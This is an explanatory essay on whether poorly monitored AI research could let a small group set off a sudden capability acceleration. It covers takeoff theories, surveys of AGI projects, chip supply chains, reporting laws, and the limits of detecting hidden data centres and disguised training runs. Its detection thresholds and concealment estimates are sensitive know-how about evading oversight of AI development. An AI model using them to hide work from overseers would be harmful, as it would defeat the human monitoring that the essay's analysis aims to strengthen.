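# Unmonitored AI development and the risk of sudden acceleration after a few breakthroughs

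## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the design, building and testing of computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Companies, universities, government laboratories and unpaid enthusiasts in many countries do this research. A few organisations, known as frontier developers, train systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some researchers worry about how little outsiders know of this work. Monitoring means that people outside a developer regularly learn who is building which systems, how capable those systems are and how fast they are improving. If there is little monitoring, a small group that finds a major improvement might set off progress too fast for others to notice or respond to.

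Written out as premises, the worry looks like this:

1. AI research is dispersed over many countries and organisations.
2. No one monitors it as a whole.
3. A few new ideas may be enough for a large gain in capability.
4. A small group could find those ideas.
5. The gain would come faster than outsiders could respond.

The conclusion is that a small group could start an advance that everyone else sees too late to influence. This does not depend on all five premises. If one company did all the world's AI research at a known address and told nobody what it found, the premise of dispersal would be false but the danger would remain. Dispersal adds to the danger indirectly, because many sites are harder to watch than one and because one group is more likely to succeed when more are searching. It can also reduce the danger, because groups working on the same problems may find the same idea within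 months of each other, which shortens anyone's lead.

The argument can also sometimes do without the premise that a few ideas are enough. A breakthrough is a single new method that yields much more capability from the same resources. A large company whose AI systems made thousands of small refinements might move just as fast without one. But a small, modestly funded group has no such systems, so for that group the argument does depend on the premise.

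The fifth premise depends on three lengths of time. T is the time from the discovery to the point where outsiders can no longer change the outcome, L is the time before they learn of the discovery, and R is the time they need to agree on a response and carry it out. Outsiders act too late if L + R is greater than T. For example, if L is three months and R is six, they finish with three months to spare when T is twelve months, but three months late when T is six. Monitoring shortens only L, so if R alone exceeds T, even perfect monitoring is not enough unless governments have prepared their response beforehand.

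Dispersal is also a different problem from secrecy inside a few large companies, though people often confuse the two. When research is dispersed, an overseer has to find out who the developers are, for example by tracking chip sales or electricity use. When a large company is secretive, the overseer already knows who the developer is but lacks the test results for its unreleased models. Reporting duties and inspectors help with that second problem, but not with a laboratory the overseer hasn't found.

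The secrecy problem extends to what may be the most important quantity, the degree to which AI speeds up AI research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They judge that the frontier developers can track it best, and that outsiders could infer it from indirect signals only far less reliably. They also expect companies to hesitate to share such figures for fear of competitors and regulators.

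### How developers train a model, and how anyone measures progress

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model's parameters start out random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program compares those probabilities with the token that came next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning ability. Developers then train it further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

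Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, needed to train a model. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 475 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would take about 17 days, but they would need a large building and a heavy power supply.

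Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods, measured by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. If a new method cut the requirement a hundredfold, 100 chips in a few racks could do the same job in the same 17 days. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck, uses the term effective compute for the amount of compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. By that measure, a hundredfold better method counts the same as a hundred times more chips. But an outsider would find the method harder to notice, because the chips need a data centre while the method may exist only in a few people's heads and files.

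Testers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by, for example, the share of programming problems a model solves. Scores become less informative as models approach 100 per cent, and they mislead when the questions have leaked into the training data. Leading benchmarks often reach that ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. A capability index partly avoids these problems by combining many tests into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses overlapping results to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version. The index's scale is a convention, so a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 50 per cent more capable than one scoring 100.

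### Where the premises come from

The argument that AI research is hard to monitor owes much to Matthew Scherer's 2016 law review article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Nuclear technology, mass manufacturing and the other major public risks of the twentieth century required expensive plants with staff on site, so regulators could easily tell who was creating a risk and where. Scherer argued that AI research differs in four ways. It is *discreet*, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It is *diffuse*, because contributors may live far apart and share no organisation. It is *discrete*, because people design separate components at different places and times without coordinating. And it is *opaque*, because a maker can keep a system's inner workings secret and others may be unable to reverse-engineer them. His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning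 code. On a single day in April 2015, nine users from at least four countries made nineteen changes to it, and some of them listed no location on their profiles.

Scherer himself doubted that the strongest AI would come from such people. Google had bought the British AI company DeepMind for $500 million in January 2014, other large firms were investing heavily, and he thought the most significant advances would likely come from companies that regulators can readily identify, especially if computing power proved crucial. The amount of computation a training run requires suggests that it did. Someone with a laptop can improve a code library but cannot train a frontier model. The terms "discreet" and "diffuse" therefore fit the spread of ideas and code better than the development of the most capable systems. For those systems, opacity is the bigger difficulty, if the term is extended to cover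 the inner workings of the company as well as those of the product.

In *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should outlaw research into more efficient AI algorithms. They write that nobody knows how many breakthroughs separate present AI from systems smart enough to do AI research and build smarter systems; it could be one, or five. They cite as precedent a single 2017 paper describing an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial hardware and so began the rise of large language models. They argue that if a later algorithm made consumer hardware sufficient, measures against superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner.

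Someone who says "one or five" breakthroughs does not know how many are needed. The number could also be fifty, or zero if more chips and steady refinement are enough. The 2017 paper is mixed evidence for the argument. Only eight people wrote it, but they worked at Google and published the method. OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later, after developers had greatly increased the compute they used. People disagree about how much of the later gain came from that one idea and how much from many smaller ones.

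The threshold Yudkowsky and Soares use, AI that can do AI research, goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

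Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps in more detail. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" development he meant development far faster than had ever occurred in any science. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under United Nations control, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

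Good's reasoning implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. A machine that can design a better one may manage only a slightly better one, and each further step may be harder than the last. An editor's note printed with the 1962 essay already raised a version of this objection: some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. The missed date doesn't refute the mechanism, since nobody had built the machine that was meant to start it, but it does show that the mechanism is little help in predicting timing. Present-day versions of the argument start at an earlier stage than Good's, with AI research automation, in which AI systems do part of the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems, long before any machine surpasses everyone at everything. If the resulting systems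 then contribute more to the next round, the process is recursive self-improvement.

### A jump, a faster rate and a rate that keeps rising

Writers on sudden progress often conflate three different things. An imaginary capability index might rise by 10 points a year until something changes after year 2.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
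| One-off jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Faster rate | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Self-reinforcing rate | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 260 |

The size of a jump, or discontinuity, is measured against the old trend. The 20 points gained in year 3 would have taken two years at the earlier rate, and progress then returns to 10 points a year. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate, here to 20 points a year, and it can happen without a jump. In the self-reinforcing series, the gain doubles each year, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 points.

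At year 3 the index stands at 140 in all three cases. An outsider who sees only one reading a year cannot tell them apart until year 4. In the self-reinforcing case, the index rises 40 points during that year, as much as in four years of the old trend.

Recursive self-improvement can settle into a faster steady rate of progress without causing an intelligence explosion. If the first round of AI help raises the yearly gain from 10 points to 15, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the yearly gains go 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, never exceeding 20. An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop strong enough to keep speeding up by itself. Whether AI research forms such a loop depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Progress can also compound without accelerating. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every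 year, the requirement falls 32-fold in five years, even though the rate of algorithmic progress is constant.

### Slow takeoff

Researchers use the word takeoff for AI's transition from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, roughly as the research group AI Impacts defines it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

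"Slow" is a strange name for a takeoff this fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, while at 3 per cent a doubling takes more than 23 years. Suppose world output rises from 100 to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years, then to 400 in the fifth. That passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, yet the economy has quadrupled in five years, which would take 47 years at 3 per cent growth. Bostrom's scale would class the same five years as moderate. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the post discusses, expected about three years between AI able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do all of them.

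Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI should come first and change the world almost as much. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky agreed that precursors always exist but denied that their effects are proportionate. He noted that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed one hour before the first critical one. He also argued that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, broke the trend in Go performance with little that was new in AI, and that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of the human effect on the environment.

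Christiano responded to the chimpanzee analogy by arguing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas developers will be, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did stumble on a small design change that opened up many fields at once, so such changes exist. Christiano's point weakens the analogy, but it does not rule out that AI developers will find such a change. Whether they will is the same uncertainty as how many breakthroughs remain.

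Total economic output can be late to show AI progress even when the technology advances steadily. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an online essay, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If everything else yields a constant 100 units a year while AI's yield grows twentyfold each year, from 0.1 to 2, 40 and 800, total output goes from 100.1 to 102, 140 and 900. That is growth of 2 per cent, then 37 per cent, then more than 500 per cent. Output more than doubles in the last year without first having doubled over four years, so the case fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Someone with figures for the AI part alone could have seen the twentyfold growth in the first year, when total output had barely changed.

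## Where AI research is done and whether a hidden project could be detected

Two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, are the closest thing to a census of AI research. They cover projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

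To find AGI projects, the researchers went through the journal and conference proceedings of the small field whose members call it AGI research. They also searched Google, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and followed up tips from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had put out anything visible in the previous three years, even a blog post. They listed separately the many organisations that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so.

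The figure of 37 countries overstates how evenly the field was spread, because it evidently includes countries that only hosted a partner. The survey's chart of home bases shows 23 flags. Almost half the projects were in the United States and five were in China. Twenty projects worked across borders, including six that worked in both China and the US.

Most of the increase from 45 to 72 came from better searching. Using the new methods, the team found 70 projects that were active in 2017, so the first survey had missed at least 25, more than a third. Nobody could have found some of them at the time. For example, a group might launch its website in 2018 and mention that it started in 2016. L, the time before outsiders learn of something, would then be about two years, even if the group was not hiding. The 2020 survey must have missed quiet groups in the same way, and it calls its count a lower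 bound.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also deliberately left out most of the field. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is the technique behind today's language models. They excluded deep-learning projects that didn't explicitly say they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one. Their list therefore omits much research that could produce a breakthrough, though it includes groups of five people or fewer. The largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, and the four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-research projects in Lausanne. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that staff numbers are a poor guide to who could succeed, but they had no way to compare funding, talent or computing power.

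The survey found no large government project. Nine projects had military connections, mostly for basic research. But the researchers used only openly published information and searched mainly in English, so they would probably have missed a secret programme. In 2025, Kuiken of the US-China Commission, which advises Congress, said he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). He offered this as a planning assumption and did not claim to have seen a secret programme.

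### Who owns the chips

Computing power is much more concentrated than AI projects are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers.

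An outsider with both the ownership data and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres would know who owns most chips but not where most of them are. The catalogue accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. It covers only the biggest and most visible sites, so a fuller search would find more.

Chips are easier to count than researchers because so few firms can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins processor and memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. An inspector could track each new chip from a handful of factories to the building that houses it. Tracking chips this way would not identify a group that rents them, but that group has to use a cloud provider.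 Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require providers to verify their customers' identities.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium, because states that controlled uranium could limit who built nuclear weapons. They want governments to track chip shipments and inventories, build location reporting into the chips, and spy on rival AI projects. States would then sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. This deterrent only works if they notice the project in time. The comparison with uranium is also imperfect, because a bomb needs a certain minimum of fissile material no matter how well it is designed, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computation that a given AI capability requires. Better methods keep reducing the amount of computation needed.

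### How small a site can be before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how well outsiders could find data centres of different sizes, measured in Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. The table shows their findings and how long each site would need for three sizes of training run, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The three run sizes come from the four proposed treaties with a fixed limit on training. One would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷.

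| H100s | Power | What an observer would see | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
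| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | The same on about ten times the scale | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Cooling equipment is the main thing that would reveal a hidden data centre. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they turn about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat, and removing it takes an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, supermarkets and mid-size offices. At 100 chips, the outdoor equipment looks like the packaged air-conditioning units on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings.

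The evidence that satellites cannot detect data centres below around 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from a single classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it (0.5 to 3.2 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one open study cannot show what an intelligence agency could do, so the real limit may be lower.

Electricity records have a similar weakness, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw the same heavy, steady load as data centres. Most commercial buildings can be told apart because they use much less at night, but the US government has identified 137 such mines in the US alone. Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. That is few enough to visit, though the true number is probably higher, since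 their data was poor for China and for companies' private facilities. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses with a load of about that size.

A state could also try to bypass the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. It notes that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so covert generation on this scale may be possible. It also reports that the computation chips do per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, a site that now needs 130 megawatts would need about 12 for the same computation, which is close to the size at which Clymer's classifier started to fail.

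The table also shows that detection depends on how much compute the worrying capability requires. If it takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need 79 years, and even one with 10,000 chips would need eight, so anyone in a hurry would have to build a site large enough for outsiders to find. But if a new method cut the requirement a hundredfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, the 1,000-chip site could finish in ten months. The breakthrough that gave a small group its advantage would also let it work at a site too small for outsiders to detect. For that reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of control do.

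All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal. They suppose that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000, but they may equally be scattered among thousands of harmless buyers.

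The search would be much easier if every new chip went straight into a monitored building, because investigators would then only have to find the older ones, and only once. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because the supply chain is narrow, and in the worst case governments could halt production. They did not examine the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. They also left out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, so their conclusions hold only if specialised AI chips remain necessary.

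### Watching a site that outsiders know about

An inspector who finds a data centre still has to work out whether it is training a new model, because the owner may falsely claim that it runs finished models for customers (inference). *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to tell the difference with an electricity meter. In synchronous training, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so the site's power draw tends to rise and fall rhythmically. The test uses a Viterbi tracker, an algorithm that infers the most likely sequence of hidden states from a series of readings. It needs at least two readings a second, far more than an electricity bill provides.

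The tracker examines five minutes of data at a time. It wrongly flags an honest site in about 1 per cent of these windows. It flags a training run several times as often, even when the operator uses the most effective disguises in the study. A single flag is weak evidence, but a day has 288 windows. If a disguised run were flagged in 3 per cent of them, an inspector would count about nine flags in a day, compared with three for an honest site, and about 60 in a week, compared with 20. In simulations, a simple rule based on such counts wrongly identified an honest site as a training site in only 2 of 2,000 cases after a day. Some forms of concealment delay detection, but they also make training slower or less efficient.

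This result applies to ordinary synchronous training at a site that has agreed to a fast meter. It would not help find an undeclared site. An observer would learn that training was happening, but not how capable the new model was or whether it used a better method.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes how inspections could work alongside other checks. Inspectors could look for hidden rooms in declared data centres and visit suspicious sites elsewhere, while cameras guard against chips being moved out. Satellite images (including infrared), news reports and social media posts about construction would help inspectors choose where to go. Suppliers' sales records could also help, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. A developer with unregistered chips might still be detected when it ordered cooling equipment. However, a government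 with something to hide could refuse to let inspectors in.

Large AI training runs are concentrated mainly in identifiable companies, and the chips come from a handful of suppliers. It is fair to say that nobody currently monitors these runs as a whole, since public records do not even show where most of the chips are. But with cooperation from chipmakers and power companies, governments could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more that nobody was deliberately hiding.

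### How much a government could hide, and for how long

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the US and China agree to slow AI development, move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres and let each other's auditors in. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly because most are in enormous sites and partly because firms such as Nvidia and TSMC have customer records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, similarly report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

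The more precise forecast, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, is for a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the agreement. The forecasters give an 80 per cent probability that it could end up with between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. They assume that the US carries out its side of the plan competently, and they say that team members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

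One per cent would still be a large number of chips, because the scenario takes place after years of further production. The group's median estimate for the secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 19 days at the rate used in the table. Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners expect a covert project to fall behind the open ones, because its computing power would be small compared with the other 99 per cent. That expectation assumes that hidden and open projects have methods of similar quality, and it would fail if the hidden project had found a much better one.

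These estimates describe how much computing power a government could hide at the start of an agreement. They do not cover how long the project would stay secret, and the median of 1.5 million chips does not account for later discovery. The length of time would probably depend more on people than on equipment. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as ways to gain confidence that no secret project exists, and they think governments could have such methods ready within a year. Some proposals also call for tracking where AI researchers work, on the theory that a secret laboratory would need to hire some of them.

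Small projects are also easier to keep secret because fewer people can expose them. Suppose each person who knows of a project has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of exposure within a year is over 99 per cent. With 20, it is about 18 per cent, and the project would more likely than not stay secret for three years. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and a security service that screens and isolates its staff could do better. But with any such figure, a small team could expect to stay secret far longer than a large organisation. It can use that extra time only if it doesn't need thousands of chips, or if it can use someone else's without explaining why.

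### Research that needs no large site

The inventors of a new training method first try it on small models. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could do in three and a half days. Sixteen H100s could run a hundred such experiments in about three weeks. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, so a group that stayed just below that size could do nearly as much without being monitored.

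A method that works on a model with a billion parameters may fail on one with a hundred billion, so a group with a promising result would not know whether the method scales until it tested it on a larger model. That test would require more chips, or a partner who owned some, which gives outsiders one more chance to notice the project. If the method is very efficient, though, even the larger test may be too small to detect.

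The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply to a model after its initial training, although larger initial runs continue to help. A group could skip the initial run, the most expensive stage of training, by starting from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. One of the draft treaties accounts for this by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training from scratch. A hundred H100s in a container could reach that lower limit in a month.

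Developers can also spread one large training run across several sites. Normally the chips in a run exchange so much data that they have to sit close together on very fast connections. Newer methods reduce how much data the sites exchange and let each site keep working while data is in transit. The AI research newsletter Import AI (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained this way. If it used a trillion tokens, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that a model with 100 billion parameters needs for 10 trillion tokens. The example shows that distributed training works at a modest size, but not how well it works at the frontier. Spreading the work makes satellite images and power records weaker evidence, because each site can be small. Chip tracking is weakened less, because the run still needs at least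 as many chips in total, unless developers can use consumer hardware.

Restrictions on chips may push researchers towards the kind of work that is hardest to observe. In written testimony to a US House committee on China, Kyle Chan said that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, have less computing power than their American rivals because of export controls, weaker domestic chips and less capital. To keep up, they have turned to algorithmic and engineering improvements, though they also have fewer chips to test them on.

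Both premises are much better supported for research ideas than for large training runs. Thousands of people in many countries can work on algorithms, and the surveys of AGI projects, though incomplete, show that small groups in many places do try. No existing or proposed verification method would reveal a good idea that its inventors kept secret. Outsiders learn about new methods mostly from researchers who choose to publish.

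### The proposal to outlaw publication

In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to block the spread of ideas as well as chips. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, and they expect some to form underground networks to share results. Police and intelligence agencies would hunt down those networks as they would someone trying to enrich uranium in a garage. They guess that if publishing such algorithms were a crime, about 99.9 per cent of people and almost every company would stop, and the rest would lose most of the academic funding such work now gets.

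They offer no evidence for the 99.9 per cent figure, and even if it is right, the remaining researchers could be enough to succeed. If 100,000 people were able to do this research, a hundred would carry on, and the 2017 paper behind today's language models had only eight authors. But those eight had Google's computers and years of other people's published work to build on. A hundred people working illegally, unable to recruit openly, rent a large cluster or read each other's results, would probably achieve much less than a hundred researchers do now. The ban would therefore be more likely to slow research than to prevent a determined group from eventually succeeding.

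The AI Futures Project makes a related argument that algorithms should be restricted because new ones can spread from open projects to hidden ones, whereas chips cannot. Its plan would let the world's computing power grow while heavily limiting progress in methods, so that hidden projects have only a small share of that power and few new methods to copy. A reader objected that a secret project could rediscover the forbidden methods. The forecaster Tom Davidson warned of "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that only regulation would keep out of AI research. If the agreement collapsed, developers could redirect them all at once. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a version of the plan that mainly limited computing power would be easier to enforce.

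A research ban would also be hard to enforce because AI research overlaps with ordinary software engineering. For example, a faster way to multiply matrices helps both people training AI models and weather forecasters. Officials would have to decide which improvements count as AI research, and a broader definition would require them to police more legitimate work. Koopmanschap and Barten mention research bans as a possible way to slow the fall in the computing power that dangerous systems need, but they leave estimating the size of the effect to future work.

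A ban on publication would also make monitoring harder, because it would remove the best evidence outsiders have about new methods. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* instead urges frontier companies to publish more about the science of AI and the capabilities of their systems, so that outside experts can project trends and improve policy. It treats this as a return to earlier practice. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how computing power, data and model design affect capability.

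The better policy depends on who is most likely to make the dangerous discovery. A small group with few chips relies heavily on published ideas, so a ban on publishing them would deprive it of something it can't easily replace. A large company with its own researchers and data centres can already make progress in secret. If the law forbade only publication, it would excuse that company from telling anyone what it had found, and governments would have to learn of it through inspectors, whistleblowers or compulsory reports.

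## What developers must report and how late outsiders learn

The EU, China and some American states require AI developers to report information to officials. Almost all of these requirements concern a model's size, its public release or an accident. To notice a sharp acceleration early, officials would need to know how fast a company's research is moving, but hardly any law requires companies to report this. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026, along with two bills then before the US Congress and one federal order that no longer applies.

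| Rule | What the developer reports, and when | Status | Would it show faster research before a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, within two weeks; serious incidents | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | No, only that a large training run exists |
| California SB 53 | Risks from internal use, every quarter; critical safety incidents, within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | Only if the company mentions it |
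| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; registration | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Only if the company mentions it |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public services | In force | No |
| US executive order (2023) | Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, planned or under way; safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No, only that a large training run exists |
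| FRONTIER Act | Risks from internal use, periodically; critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Bill | Only if the company mentions it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Internal models that can speed up or automate AI research | Bill | Yes, if the company recognises the ability and reports it |

### What the laws ask for

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day of a ten-month training run totaling 10²⁷ FLOP, so the Commission should hear of the model long before anyone can use it. But the notice would not show whether the developer's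 researchers were working at last year's speed or three times as fast.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules by requesting technical documents, running its own evaluations, demanding corrections and imposing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also hired 38 more people and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. By May, before it had these powers, EU officials had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model the company had given to selected partners, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. The British AI Security Institute was the only public body that had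 tested the model directly.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the subjects as security, outside evaluation, monitoring of models after release, and the copyright status of training data. An official could learn a good deal from the answers about how carefully a company works, but little about how fast it is developing AI.

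Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared California's SB 53 with the EU rules, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill. SB 53 explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that thought its research was accelerating dangerously might say so in that summary, and the state could then pass it to the federal government.

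The quarterly summary is a weak warning because it gives the company's conclusions without the test data behind them, and nobody checks it. The law also requires companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but does not define the word. Each company decides for itself which changes to a model are large enough to disclose between reports. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to disclose. If research ran at four times its former speed, the three months between reports would contain a year of progress at the old rate.

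New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions as California's law. Unlike California's, it requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials at least know whom to ask. It lacks California's protections for employees who report safety concerns.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from services that could influence public opinion. The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese company could therefore automate much of its own research without filing anything under these rules.

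The US government once required earlier reporting than any of these rules do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and about any very large cluster of chips they owned. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

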